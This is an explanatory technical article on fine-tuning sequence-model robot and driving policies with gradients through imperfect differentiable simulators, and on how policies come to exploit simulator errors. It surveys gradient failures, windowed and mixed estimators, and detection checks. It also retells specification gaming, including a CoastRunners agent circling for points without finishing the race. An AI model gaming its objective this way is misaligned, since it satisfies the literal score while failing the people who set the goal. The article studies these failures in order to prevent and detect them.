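# Fine-tuning a sequence-model policy by gradients through an imperfect simulator: how the policy exploits simulator errors, and how to prevent and detect it

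## Policies, simulators and the gap between them

A control policy is a function that chooses a machine's next action from what its sensors have measured so far. Engineers now often build policies from sequence models, the kind of neural network behind language models, and pretrain them on recordings of competent behaviour. They can then fine-tune the policy in a simulator, a program that predicts how the machine and its surroundings respond to each action. The policy runs in the simulator and receives a score, and an optimiser changes the policy's parameters to raise the score. If the simulator also supplies derivatives, the optimiser can compute the gradient of the score through the simulated physics and use it to update the parameters.

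No simulator matches the real machine exactly, so a policy can score higher in simulation by relying on an error in the simulated physics, while the real machine performs no better, or worse, than before. This is called simulator exploitation, or model exploitation in papers about simulators learned from data.

### States, actions and returns

Suppose a four-legged robot has to walk across a room. Its *state* is everything about it now that affects what happens next: joint angles and speeds, the tilt and velocity of the body, and which feet touch the floor. Perhaps fifty times a second, the policy chooses an *action*, which here is a target angle for each of twelve leg motors. The legs move, the feet push on the floor, and the robot enters a new state. A formula that the designer wrote in advance scores each step. This score, the *reward*, includes points for forward progress, a small deduction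 for energy use and a large one for falling. *Reinforcement learning* is learning by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains it with a household robot that earns reward for bringing a mug nearer to the sink and loses some for breaking it.

A *rollout* is one run of the policy, in which each state follows from the last state and action. Its *return* is the total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less:

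G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and 1/(1 − γ) gives the *effective horizon*, roughly the number of future steps that matter to the return. At γ = 0.99 that is 100 steps, or two seconds of walking. At γ = 0.9 it is ten steps, or a fifth of a second. Starting positions, sensor noise and floors vary from run to run, so engineers compare policies by expected return, the average of G over many rollouts. A policy's simulated return is its average in the simulator, and its real return is its average on the robot. The optimiser works on the simulated return, although the robot's owner wants a high real return.

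### Policies that read a history

A walking robot seldom measures its whole state. It has no sensor for how slippery the floor is or how far a gearbox has worn. Recent observations and actions often contain evidence of these conditions, though. For example, a foot that has travelled further than the last few commands account for is probably sliding. A *sequence-model policy* takes in a history of observations and actions and outputs the next action or a run of actions, so it can use this evidence.

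One design is the *decision transformer*, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021. It treats control as sequence completion. *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients* (Luo and Zhu, 2026) describes its input at each time step as the state, the action, and the *return-to-go*, which is the reward still to come in the run. The network reads a fixed number of past steps and outputs the next action. During training, the return-to-go comes from the recorded run. The future reward is unknown when the policy is used, so the operator supplies a desired value, and the network outputs actions like those that accompanied such values in the training data.

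A *recurrent* policy compresses the past into a vector, the hidden state, which it updates at every step. *Autonomous Vehicle Controllers From End-to-End Differentiable Simulation* (Nachkov, Paudel and Van Gool, 2024) describes one trained to drive simulated cars. A *diffusion policy* starts from random numbers and removes noise over several passes to produce a plausible sequence of actions. The robot carries out the first few, and the policy then generates a new sequence.

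Pretraining usually means imitation, also known as behaviour cloning. The engineer collects recordings from a human operator or an older controller and trains the network to output the recorded action at each moment. This is ordinary supervised learning, which is stable, takes little compute and needs no simulator, but the policy can fail once it runs on its own. Nachkov and colleagues fitted a cloned policy to a single recorded drive, and it learned the actions along that drive very accurately. It still failed to reproduce the drive in a rollout, because tiny errors in the actions moved the car slightly off the recorded path, where the policy had seen no examples, and the errors accumulated.

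The imitation loss also does not distinguish harmless deviations from dangerous ones. Nachkov and colleagues compared a cloned policy with one trained by gradients through the driving simulator, with distance from the recorded path as its loss in place of a reward. With a bicycle model of steering and 32 sampled rollouts per scene, the cloned policy stayed closer to the recorded path (average error 1.42 against 2.01) but had a higher rate of overlap with other objects, in effect collisions (0.25 against 0.08). Training and testing used the same simulated dynamics, so these results are evidence about the value of training in rollouts, but not about how either policy would drive a real car.

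Fine-tuning for a score can also produce behaviour better than the recordings, which imitation cannot. Luo and Zhu, drawing on earlier work by Yan and colleagues, explain that supervised training teaches a decision transformer how the action should change when the requested return changes. Improving on the recordings requires knowing the reverse, how the return changes when the action changes, and this matters most when the recordings are mediocre. Luo and Zhu estimate this derivative from sampled returns on simulated benchmarks, without derivatives of the physics. A differentiable simulator can compute it more directly, but both the score and its gradient then depend on the accuracy of the simulator's physics.

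### Hand-written and learned simulators

Some simulators use equations derived from physical laws. In *Noise and the reality gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey built one for the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across. They derived equations for its wheels and sensors from elementary physics, then fitted the constants to measurements on the real robot. For example, they modelled an infrared distance reading as a sum over ten rays, each contributing cos β · (a/d² + b), where β is the angle at which the ray leaves the sensor, d is the distance to the nearest object along the ray, and a and b are fitted constants. They left out the height of objects and the differences between individual sensors, and advanced the simulation in steps of a tenth of a second.

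Simulating the walking robot involves the same kind of choices. The simulator may use one friction coefficient for a floor that has dust in one corner and carpet in another. It may treat the contact between foot and ground as a stiff spring, or as perfectly rigid, although a real rubber foot deforms and creeps. Its motors often respond at once, while real motors lag behind the command. Some simulators omit an effect entirely. Waymax, the driving simulator that Nachkov and colleagues used, has no rigid-body collisions, so two simulated cars can occupy the same spot.

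A learned simulator, or *world model*, replaces the equations with a network fitted to recorded transitions. Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, give the usual recipe. Writing f̂ for the network and D for the set of recorded transitions, they minimise the average over D of

‖sₜ₊₁ − f̂(sₜ, aₜ)‖²,

the squared distance between the state that followed and the state that the network predicts. The average runs only over the data. If the recordings show the robot trotting upright at moderate speed, nothing in this formula constrains the prediction for a robot that leans forty degrees at a sprint, and the network still outputs a definite next state there.

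A world model typically errs where its training data has gaps, but it can also err in situations the data covers. In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a recurrent network on 10,000 rollouts of a random policy in a video game where the player dodges fireballs. The network reproduced the game's look and rules well enough to train a policy in it, but it could not keep track of the number of monsters across the room.

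### Three outcomes that look alike

Suppose an engineer fine-tunes the walking policy, but the real robot then walks less well than expected. This may have happened for at least three reasons, each requiring a different fix. The engineer can tell them apart by comparing the simulated and real returns before and after fine-tuning. The numbers in this table are invented to show the pattern.

| What happened | Simulated return, before and after | Real return, before and after |
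|---|---|---|
| Transfer loss | 100, then 160 | 90, then 120 |
| Bad gradient | 100, then 101 | 90, then 90 |
| Simulator exploitation | 100, then 180 | 90, then 60 |

With a *transfer loss*, the robot does worse on the real floor than in the simulator, but still better than it did before fine-tuning. Part of the gain is lost because real friction and motors differ slightly from the simulated ones. A more accurate simulator might recover some of that loss.

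With a *bad gradient*, even the simulated return fails to improve. Differentiating a long rollout involves multiplying many derivatives together, and the product can grow enormous or shrink to almost nothing. Kurutach and colleagues found that capping the size of the gradient usually dealt with exploding gradients, but vanishing gradients still left policies stuck in poor solutions. Randomly sampling actions also adds noise, which compounds along the rollout and may obscure the useful signal. These are optimisation problems, so making the simulator match the real floor more closely would not by itself fix them.

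In *simulator exploitation*, the optimiser succeeds at its task of raising the simulated return, but does so by using the simulator's errors. Suppose the simulated floor has too much grip. A gait with longer, flatter pushes goes faster there, so each update lengthens the push a little and the simulated return climbs steadily. On the real floor, the feet slide out. The word "exploit" doesn't imply intent, since the updates just follow a score that is wrong in that region. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a simulator as exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the simulator but lower in reality, whereas a transfer loss leaves the ranking unchanged.

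Both patterns appeared in the fireball game, where Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers inside the world model and then tested them in the actual game, which stood in for reality. They used evolutionary search instead of gradients. At one setting of the model's randomness, the controller survived 1,145 time steps in the model and 868 in the game, well above a random policy's 210. At a much lower setting, it survived 2,086 steps in the model and 193 in the game, no better than the random policy. Survival times varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 511 around the 868, so a few trials in the game could easily have suggested the wrong diagnosis. A policy may also gain some real skill and some fictitious score in the same fine-tuning run.

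*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the outcome its designer intended. Dharna and colleagues retell a case in which a program playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled a lagoon to hit three reappearing targets. It outscored human players by 20 per cent on average without finishing the race, so the fault was in the reward rather than the physics.

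### How the worry acquired its name

Roboticists described the problem well before they agreed on a term for it. Rodney Brooks warned in 1992 that programs that worked well on simulated robots would almost certainly fail on real ones. Jakobi and colleagues tested how far careful modelling could prevent this failure. They evolved recurrent controllers in their Khepera simulator, using random variation and selection without gradients, and loaded the controllers onto the real robot. They did thirty evolutionary runs, covering two tasks (avoiding obstacles and approaching a lamp) and three levels of simulated noise: none, the level they had measured on the robot, and twice that level.

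Behaviour in simulation matched behaviour on the real robot best when the simulator used the measured level of noise. The researchers scored the match at about 8 out of 10 on average at that level, and between 5.4 and 6.8 at the others. These figures are rough, because each condition had only five runs and the scoring was subjective. Both too little and too much simulated noise allowed controllers to evolve behaviour that could only work in the simulator. In the noiseless simulator, one controller turned exactly ninety degrees at every wall and circled the arena indefinitely with a high score. The real robot never turned exactly ninety degrees, and it ran into things because the controller ignored the sensors on one side. Another controller, evolved with doubled noise, needed the extra noise to push both of its light sensors over a threshold at once. On the real robot, it jittered from side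 to side and barely approached the lamp.

The same fault appeared in a learned model in 1996, in Schneider's *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning*. A simulated cart had to carry an upright pole to a target without dropping it. Schneider fitted a model to 50 data points from a cautious controller and computed the best plan as if the model were correct. The plan worked from 12 units away but crashed from further out, because it led far outside the pole angles and speeds in the data. When the planner accounted for the model's uncertainty, the cart travelled from 17 units away without a fall, and the manoeuvre's cost function value halved over three trials as new data came in. The policy used only the current state.

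In the early 2010s, researchers wrote of "model bias" and "compounding error". *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* finds no single origin for the term "model exploitation". It cites Kurutach and colleagues among those who began to describe policies as exploiting regions with little data, and dates the phrase itself to the period after Ha and Schmidhuber and *When to Trust Your Model* (2019). It also cites Schneider as an early user of the verb, though his title refers to exploiting the uncertainty estimate, which is the remedy for the problem.

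Papers use the phrase loosely. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on learning from fixed datasets, applies it to policies that learn to reach unfamiliar states where the model's predictions are too favourable, and so perform much worse than predicted. *Dream-MPC* (2026) checks for exploitation by subtracting predicted from actual returns, and reports small differences on a simulated swing-up task. *When to Trust Your Model* plots the two returns against each other for a simulated one-legged hopper and finds them highly correlated when rollouts in the model are short. Close agreement is reassuring, but a wide gap is ambiguous, because an ordinary transfer loss also produces one. Distinguishing the two cases also requires the real return of the policy before fine-tuning.

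## Computing the gradient through a simulated rollout

In each iteration of gradient-based fine-tuning, the policy runs in the simulator for a number of steps, and a reward or loss function scores the run. The chain rule gives the derivative of the score with respect to every policy parameter, and the optimiser moves the parameters slightly in the direction that improves the score. Most reinforcement learning has no access to the derivatives of the physics, so it estimates the gradient from the scores of many runs.

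### The chain rule through physics and policy

The policy π, with parameters θ, chooses the action aₜ = π(sₜ; θ), and the simulator f computes the next state sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ). A small change in θ changes each action, which changes the next state and, through it, every later state. Four Jacobians (matrices of partial derivatives) describe how small changes pass through a single step.

| Factor | Derivative | Meaning for the walking robot |
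|---|---|---|
| Pₜ | ∂π/∂θ | how the motor command changes with the policy's parameters |
| Bₜ | ∂f/∂a | how the next state changes with the command |
| Aₜ | ∂f/∂s | how the next state changes with the present one, if the command stays the same |
| Kₜ | ∂π/∂s | how the command changes with the present state |

If the robot leans slightly further forward, gravity makes the lean grow (A), while the policy notices the lean and corrects it (K, acting through B). The matrix Mₜ = Aₜ + BₜKₜ combines the two and gives the total effect of a small disturbance on the next state. The effect of θ on the state at time t is then a sum over all earlier actions:

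dsₜ/dθ = Σₖ₍ₖ₍ₜ₎₎ Mₜ₋₁ Mₜ₋₂ … Mₖ₊₁ Bₖ Pₖ, with k running from 0 to t − 1.

Read from the right, each term follows one action's influence. The parameters alter action k, the action alters the next state, and the M matrices carry the alteration forward to time t. When k = t − 1 there are no M matrices to apply. If the reward depends only on the state, the gradient of the return is

dG/dθ = Σₜ γᵗ (∂r/∂sₜ)(dsₜ/dθ).

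A reward that also depends on the action, such as a deduction for energy use, adds γᵗ (∂r/∂aₜ)(Pₜ + Kₜ dsₜ/dθ) at each step.

In practice, software evaluates these products from the end of the run to the beginning. It starts with the derivative of the score with respect to the last state and multiplies it by each step's Jacobians in turn. A single backward pass gives the derivative for every parameter, but the computer has to store or recompute the whole forward run.

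In a small example, a simulated cart at position x on a line should reach position 1. Each action u moves the cart by u, so x′ = x + u. At each step, the policy covers a fraction θ of the remaining distance, so u = θ(1 − x). The cart starts at x₀ = 0 and takes two steps, and the loss is (x₂ − 1)². We assume that the real cart moves in the same way.

After one step the remaining distance is 1 − θ, and after two it is (1 − θ)², so the loss is (1 − θ)⁴. At θ = 0.5, the cart moves to 0.5 and then to 0.75, for a loss of 0.0625. The factors are A = 1, B = 1 and K = −0.5, which gives M = 0.5. M is less than 1 because a cart that goes further on its first step has less distance left and goes less far on its second. The parameter derivatives are P₀ = 1 and P₁ = 0.5, and the derivative of the loss with respect to x₂ is 2(0.75 − 1) = −0.5. The gradient is therefore

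−0.5 × (0.5 × 1 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) = −0.5,

and each action contributes half of it. A gradient step of size 0.2 raises θ to 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6, and the loss falls to 0.4⁴ = 0.0256. It is worth checking such a calculation by finite differences. The loss is about 0.0630 at θ = 0.499 and 0.0620 at θ = 0.501, which again gives a slope of −0.5.

### Gradients through the policy's memory

The cart's policy uses only the current position, but a sequence model also uses what it stored at earlier steps. An early state can therefore affect a late action directly, and the gradient must include these extra paths. The formulas above still hold if the state s includes the policy's memory, but M becomes much larger.

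Li, Huang and Duan (2026), in *When Does Backpropagating Through Policy Memory Matter?*, separate two kinds of path with a one-line example. Suppose that at an early step the policy stores n = w·s, where s is its position and w is a parameter, and that a later action is u·n. Through the stored value, the derivative of the later action with respect to w is

u·s + u·w·(ds/dw).

The researchers call the first term *representation credit*, and it reflects how w encodes the position. They call the second *closed-loop credit*. It exists because w also influenced the earlier actions that brought the machine to s, and computing it requires the derivatives of the physics.

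They trained small transformers from scratch to fly a simulated quadrotor along a moving path for 32 steps. To measure what each term contributes, they blocked one or both kinds of credit in the backward pass and left the forward computation unchanged. They ran each condition with 16 random seeds. Training and testing used the same simulated physics, so the results concern optimisation, not transfer to a real quadrotor.

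With exact velocity readings, blocking credit through memory changed the policy's final tracking error by at most 0.3 per cent on average. When the readings were very noisy or missing, blocking one or both kinds of credit raised the error by 13 to 34 per cent. A policy that could not read its memory had 107 per cent more error when velocity was missing.

Blocking the gradient at every observation, including the current one, did much more harm than blocking memory alone, raising the error by 51 to 107 per cent even with exact velocity. In the cart example, blocking the gradient this way sets K to zero and changes the gradient from −0.5 to −0.75, because the calculation no longer accounts for the second move shrinking when the first one grows. Li and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the quadrotor.

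Practitioners sometimes weaken the gradient between consecutive physical states to keep it stable. When velocity was missing, multiplying this gradient by 0.8 at each step removed the benefit of closed-loop credit, but representation credit still helped. This difference held in 14 of 16 new seeds. However, weakening the gradient also raised the uncut policy's error to between 1.6 and 1.9 times its former level. Removing the state-to-state gradient entirely stalled training with at least 16 times the error.

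The pattern did not fully hold on other machines. In a simulated fixed-wing aircraft, blocking only closed-loop credit did almost no harm, and cart-pole training was too unstable for a comparison. The size of a gradient component also did not show how much it mattered. With slightly noisy velocity, representation credit was 1.74 times as large as the full gradient, yet removing it did no harm. Li and colleagues therefore recommend using short trial runs rather than gradient measurements to decide what to cut.

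In their closest case to fine-tuning, they added a small correction layer to a pretrained model of ship motion and trained it through 288-step rollouts. Cutting the gradient through memory changed the model's error on held-out ship tracks by at most about 1.5 per cent. However, the runs without closed-loop credit produced 243 numerical failures, such as overflowing gradients, against 13 in the runs that kept it, so cutting part of a gradient doesn't always make training more stable.

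### Two driving models trained through their own rollouts

*CaFe* (Tung, Phoolari and colleagues, 2026) is a traffic model in which a diffusion model drives all the vehicles. The diffusion model is first pretrained to remove noise from recorded driving. It plans eight seconds of acceleration and turning for each vehicle, and simple differentiable equations of motion convert the plan into a path. The vehicles carry out the first second of the plan. The model then shifts the rest forward, adds some noise and starts the next plan from the result.

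During fine-tuning, the model repeats this cycle eight times, and gradients flow back through both the executed states and the reused plans. An early plan therefore receives part of the gradient from errors that it causes several seconds later. The researchers run each scene M times and score the set of paths against the recorded one:

average distance to the recording − ½ × average distance between pairs of runs.

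The first term pulls the runs towards the recording, and the second discourages the model from producing the same future every time. In half the scenes, most vehicles follow their recorded paths while the model still plans for them, so the model also learns to recover when the actual motion differs from its earlier plan.

CaFe fine-tunes a pretrained sequence model through simulated motion, but it trains the model to resemble recorded driving, and no physical vehicle ran the fine-tuned model. Its main comparisons vary what each simulated driver can know about the others' intentions, and don't isolate how much the closed-loop fine-tuning contributed.

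Nachkov and colleagues cut more of the gradient when training driving policies in Waymax. They pass it from each new vehicle position through the steering dynamics to the action, and through the recurrent network's hidden state to earlier steps, but treat the preceding simulator state and observation as constants. In the cart example, the corresponding cut would leave only the second action's share of the gradient, −0.25. To compensate, they compare every position with the recorded path, so each action has its own loss. Training is slower, but the gradient takes less computation and avoids long products of physical derivatives. Li and colleagues group this design with their own cut at every observation, although they measured the harm from cutting only on the quadrotor.

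A differentiable simulator can still have parts without a useful derivative. Nachkov and colleagues had to rewrite the heading angle calculation, which jumped when the angle wrapped around, and add a small constant inside a square root, whose derivative is undefined at zero. Waymax also reports collisions and departures from the road as yes or no, which gives no gradient. A follow-up, *Autonomous Vehicle Path Planning by Searching With Differentiable Simulation* (Nachkov, Zaech and colleagues, 2025), trained a small network to predict these events and differentiated that instead. It used the resulting gradients to adjust planned actions while driving in the simulator. The network provides the missing gradient, but it is another approximation that can be wrong.

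### When the gradient is wrong or useless

A gradient can fail even when the simulator matches the real machine perfectly. One cause is the repeated multiplication by M. If M is 1.1 at every step, a disturbance grows almost 14,000-fold in 100 steps, so distant effects dominate the gradient. If M is 0.9, the disturbance shrinks to less than 0.003% of its original size, and distant effects contribute almost nothing.

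Xu, Makoviychuk and colleagues (2022), in *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation*, demonstrated the problem using a simulated humanoid walking for up to 1,000 steps. They varied one weight of a trained policy and plotted the loss, which jumped up and down sharply, partly because runs ended early when the humanoid fell. The gradient's size exceeded one million. The slope at one point on such a curve gives little information about the loss even a short distance away.

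Discontinuities cause a different error. Suppose a policy throws a ball and scores 1 if the ball clears a wall and 0 if it doesn't. Let θ be the intended margin over the wall and w a random error with standard deviation σ. The score is then a step (Heaviside) function of θ + w, equal to 1 when θ + w is at least zero. The average score over the random errors rises smoothly with θ, and its true slope at θ = 0 and σ = 1 is about 0.40.

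There are two standard ways to estimate that slope from samples:

- The first-order estimate averages the derivatives of the individual throws, f′(θ + w).
- The zeroth-order estimate averages [f(θ + w) − f(θ)] · w/σ², which uses only the scores.

Each throw has a derivative of zero, because a tiny change in θ almost never turns a miss into a success. The first-order estimate is therefore zero however many throws it includes. Its measured variance is also zero, so the error can't be detected from the estimate or its variance. The zeroth-order estimate is noisier but correct on average, because it compares throws on either side of the wall. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) uses the step function to show that first-order gradients can be biased where zeroth-order ones are not.

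Replacing the jump with a steep ramp removes the bias in theory, but often not in practice. Suppose a sampled derivative is 1,000 with probability 0.001 and zero otherwise, so that its true average is 1. With 100 samples per batch, about nine batches in ten contain only zeros, and the rest give an estimate of at least 10. Suh and colleagues call this *empirical bias*. The estimator is correct on average, but in most batches of a realistic size its estimate looks precise and is wrong.

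Friction and contact produce ramps of this kind. Friction on a sliding foot abruptly reverses when the foot changes direction, and many simulators spread this reversal over a narrow band of speeds. A narrower band makes the friction more realistic but makes the informative gradient samples rarer and larger. An engineer can therefore improve the gradient by smoothing the simulated physics, but this makes the simulator less accurate.

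Georgiev, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Horizon Actor-Critic for Policy Learning in Contact-Rich Differentiable Simulation*, put the effects of length and stiffness into one bound. Over H steps, the gap between the first-order and zeroth-order estimates is at most

H · B_r · B_π · (½ + B_f^(H−1)),

where B_r, B_π and B_f are limits on the derivatives of the reward, policy and physics. Stiff contact makes B_f large, and the exponent compounds it. They checked the prediction with a simulated ball thrown at a wall, using 1,024 samples of each estimate. The error stayed low until the ball hit the wall, and then grew.

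### Shorter windows with a learned value function

Xu and colleagues avoid the long products by dividing the run into short windows. Their method, short-horizon actor-critic or SHAC, trains a second network V to predict the reward still to come from a given state. The policy then maximises

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(h−1) r₍ₕ₋₁₎ + γʰ V(sₕ),

with the window length h set to 32 steps in their humanoid example. Gradients pass through the physics inside the window and through V at its end, but never into the previous window. V is a smooth network, so it also smooths over the jumps that falls introduce. On a simulated humanoid driven by muscles, SHAC trained more than 17 times faster than the best established reinforcement-learning method in the comparison.

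Each new window begins where the last one ended, so SHAC computes each gradient over a short window of a longer simulated run. Some researchers instead limit exploitation by keeping the run itself short. Using a window also makes the update depend on V, which may be wrong. On a simulated four-legged robot, Georgiev and colleagues found that SHAC earned the most reward with a window of about 28 steps, close to the length of one gait cycle.

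Their method, AHAC, adjusts the window's length to avoid stiff contacts. The simplest version ends the window whenever the derivative of the physics exceeds a threshold, and it beat SHAC on a simulated one-legged hopper. Separate cut-offs are impractical when many simulations run in parallel, so the full version learns one length for all of them. It earned 40 per cent more reward than methods without simulator gradients across a set of simulated locomotion tasks. The drawback is that a walking policy affects its later motion through its footfalls, and a window that ends at a footfall loses the direct gradient through it.

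### Mixing the two estimates

Instead of choosing between the estimates, an optimiser can combine them:

g = αg₁ + (1 − α)g₀,

where g₁ is the first-order estimate and g₀ the zeroth-order one. Earlier work by Parmas and colleagues set α from their variances, as Var(g₀) / (Var(g₀) + Var(g₁)). If the zeroth-order estimate has nine times the variance of the first-order one, α is 0.9. For independent, unbiased estimates with known variances, this weighting gives the least noisy mixture.

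This rule fails in the thrown-ball example. The first-order samples are all zero, so their measured variance is also zero, α becomes 1 and the optimiser uses only the first-order estimate, which is wrong. Suh and colleagues therefore reduce α when the two estimates differ by more than a chosen tolerance, after allowing for noise in the zeroth-order estimate.

Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, re-examined this method and found that the tolerance needs tuning for each task. The check also relies on the noisy zeroth-order estimate, so it needs many samples. Their replacement compares the variation in the scores with the variation in the derivatives. On a smooth curve, scores that vary a lot imply derivatives that vary too. The method trusts the first-order estimate only if the variance of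 the derivatives, plus an allowance for sampling error, is at least

2(1 − c) · Var(f)/σ² − 2‖average derivative‖².

The constant c, set to 0.3 in all these experiments, controls how far the curve may depart from a parabola. For the thrown ball at θ = 0 and σ = 1, half the throws succeed, so Var(f) is 0.25 and the threshold is 0.35. The derivatives have zero variance, so the test fails and the method uses the scores instead. On the problems from Suh and colleagues' paper, the new test performed at least as well as the original method.

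Onoda and colleagues then asked whether empirical bias is the main obstacle on standard simulated robots. They applied plain variance weighting separately at every time step, without testing for discontinuities, and it performed strongly. They concluded that bias contributed little in those tasks and that controlling variance was often enough. The 2022 warning therefore matters less in practice, but it isn't refuted, because variance weighting still fails on the step function. Two recent studies of simulated humanoids also focus on erratic derivatives at contact. One averages the derivatives over nearby contacts, and the other limits the largest ones.

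### Keeping stiff contact in the simulator

*Bundled Contact Gradients* (Aditya, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) smooths the gradient only at hard impacts. When the force on a foot exceeds 400 newtons, which is more than the robot's weight, the simulator makes ten copies of the current state, with the foot's position shifted by about a centimetre and its velocity by about two centimetres per second. It applies the same actions to all ten for two control steps, then averages their states and continues from the average. Differentiating the average also averages the ten sets of derivatives, so no single contact dominates the gradient.

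Researchers trained policies to imitate running, jumping, fighting and dancing on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, using three contact stiffnesses, then tested them in MuJoCo, a separate simulator. The robot fell in all 20 test runs with policies trained on the softest contact, in 16 with the middle setting, and in none with the stiffest. Depending on the motion, the softest setting let the feet sink between 10.6 and 13.5 millimetres further into the floor during training than in MuJoCo. Soft contact made the gradient easier to compute, but the policies learned to rely on the feet sinking into the floor, which happened less in MuJoCo.

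At the stiffest setting, SHAC without the averaging stalled at a low reward. With averaging, it reached rewards comparable to those of PPO, the most common zeroth-order method in robotics, with less than a tenth of the samples. SHAC with averaging also had a lower average position error than PPO in MuJoCo on three of the four motions. PPO was slightly more accurate on the jump (18.0 centimetres against 18.6), but its robot kept both feet on the ground. The policies trained with averaging then ran on a real G1 without further training. This is a rare hardware test of a policy trained with simulator gradients, but the only evidence is videos of successful motions, with no measured return or failure rate.

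*VMimic* (Lu and Chen, 2026) keeps MuJoCo's full contact calculation for the same robot and differentiates it almost exactly. Its policy reads the last ten frames of sensor data and learns 40 recorded motions. Lu and Chen first ran SHAC with these derivatives, but all three runs hit SHAC's limit on gradient size and stopped within four minutes. In one run, the batch that triggered the stop contained 131,072 sampled action gradients. A single one was 2.2 billion times the median, while the typical gradient had not changed.

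Lu and Chen limit each sample's action gradient to three times the batch median at every step of the backward pass. Scaling down the whole batch to control one sample with a very large gradient would reduce the other samples' gradients to almost nothing. They also freeze a few derivatives that would otherwise become infinite, for example when the feet nearly touch. They then convert the gradients into small target changes for the actions and fit the policy to those targets, so the scale of the gradient no longer determines the size of the update.

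In one version of the method, removing the per-sample limit made one of three runs diverge and lowered the others' score from 0.855 to 0.562, where 1 is the maximum. The complete method scored 0.875 after three hours. SHAC did much better, scoring 0.816 in the same time, once the researchers changed its safeguards to clip large gradients and continue training. Its early failure was therefore partly due to the stopping rule. With extreme samples limited, a 64-step window worked better than a 32-step one, probably because it relied less on the learned value function.

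Lu and Chen also compared exact derivatives with those of a learned world model at the same simulated states. The two pointed in similar directions for most samples, with a median cosine similarity of about 0.9. They differed mainly on the largest 0.1 per cent of gradients, where the world model's were less than half the size of the exact ones. Correcting the derivative for motors at their force limit changed about a fifth of the gradients but did not improve learning. All of these tests were in simulation.

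### Recognising a failed gradient

When the gradient fails, the simulated return usually stalls, swings or collapses, so an engineer can look for the failure before putting the policy on a robot. Exploitation instead makes the simulated return rise.

A flat curve alone isn't proof, since the learning rate may be too low or the pretrained policy may already be near a local optimum. Several checks help separate these cases. Finite differences, as in the cart example, test the code at a smooth point. Near a suspected discontinuity, a large batch of zeroth-order samples gives an independent estimate of the slope. Comparing the largest sampled gradient with the median reveals outliers like the one that stopped SHAC, which an average would hide. If a shorter window makes the return rise again, the long product of derivatives probably caused the flat curve.

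The engineer should also look at the whole training curve, because a single measurement at the end can miss that a policy had a much lower error earlier. In the cart-pole runs of Li and colleagues, 23 of 64 policies finished training with at least twice their lowest error.

None of these checks tests whether the simulator's physics is accurate. As Onoda and colleagues point out, an "unbiased" gradient is unbiased for the simulated objective, and transfer to the real world is a separate problem. If the simulated floor has too much grip, a more accurate gradient will train the policy more efficiently to exploit that grip with a longer push.

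## Why the optimiser finds errors in its favour

For any policy, the simulated return is the real return plus an error:

Ĵ(θ) = J(θ) + E(θ).

Here θ denotes the policy's parameters, Ĵ the simulated return, J the real return, and E = Ĵ − J the simulator's error. E is positive when the simulator overestimates a policy's return and negative when it underestimates it. The optimiser uses only Ĵ, and an increase in E raises Ĵ as much as an equal increase in J.

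An error that is the same for every policy does no harm. If the simulator adds 20 points to every gait, the best gait in simulation is still the best one on the real floor. The trouble comes from errors that differ between policies, because maximising the sum then favours policies with a large E. Between any two points in training,

change in real return = change in simulated return − change in error.

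In the invented exploitation example from the first section, the simulated return rose by 80 while the real return fell by 30, so the error grew by 110. When fine-tuning raises the simulated return, the real return can fall only if the error grows by more than the simulated gain.

### A policy that improves and then gets worse

Suppose fine-tuning changes a single number t, the amount by which the walking robot lengthens its push, starting from t = 0. The real return is 2t − t², because a longer push covers more ground but also slips more. The simulator includes only half the loss from slipping, so the simulated return is 2t − 0.5t² and the error is 0.5t².

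| t | Real return | Simulated return | Slope of real return | Slope of simulated return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.875 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

Both returns rise until t = 1. From t = 1 to t = 2, the simulated return climbs from 1.5 to 2 while the real one falls from 1 to 0. With a step size of 0.1, gradient ascent passes t = 1 on its seventh update. After 20 updates, t is about 1.76, the simulated return is 1.97 and the real return has fallen to 0.43. The simulated curve flattens smoothly throughout, so it doesn't show where the real return began to fall.

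An engineer who stopped at t = 1.5 and tested the robot only before and after fine-tuning would find a real gain of 0.75, compared with a simulated gain of 1.875. The gap would look like an ordinary transfer loss, even though the last third of the change in t made the robot worse.

The simulated slope is the sum of the real slope, 2 − 2t, and the slope of the error, t. At first the real slope makes up almost all of it, but the error contributes more than half once t exceeds 2/3, and all of it at t = 1. In most problems with a smooth real return, the gradient of J is zero at the best real policy, so any simulated gradient there comes entirely from the error, and following it moves the policy away from the optimum. Exploitation can therefore begin late in a run that had been making real progress.

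With many parameters, the two gradients need not be exactly opposed. A small step along the simulated gradient changes the real return in proportion to

∇J · ∇Ĵ = ‖∇J‖² + ∇J · ∇E.

The step does harm only if this quantity is negative, which requires the error gradient to point against the real gradient and be larger than it. These conditions are easier to meet when the real gradient is small.

### Selection without gradients

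Choosing the highest of several noisy scores favours overestimates, with or without gradients. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows this for decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the estimate for the chosen option is too high on average.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof of the curse. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the truly best option's, which averages zero. The proof doesn't require the errors to be independent or normally distributed.

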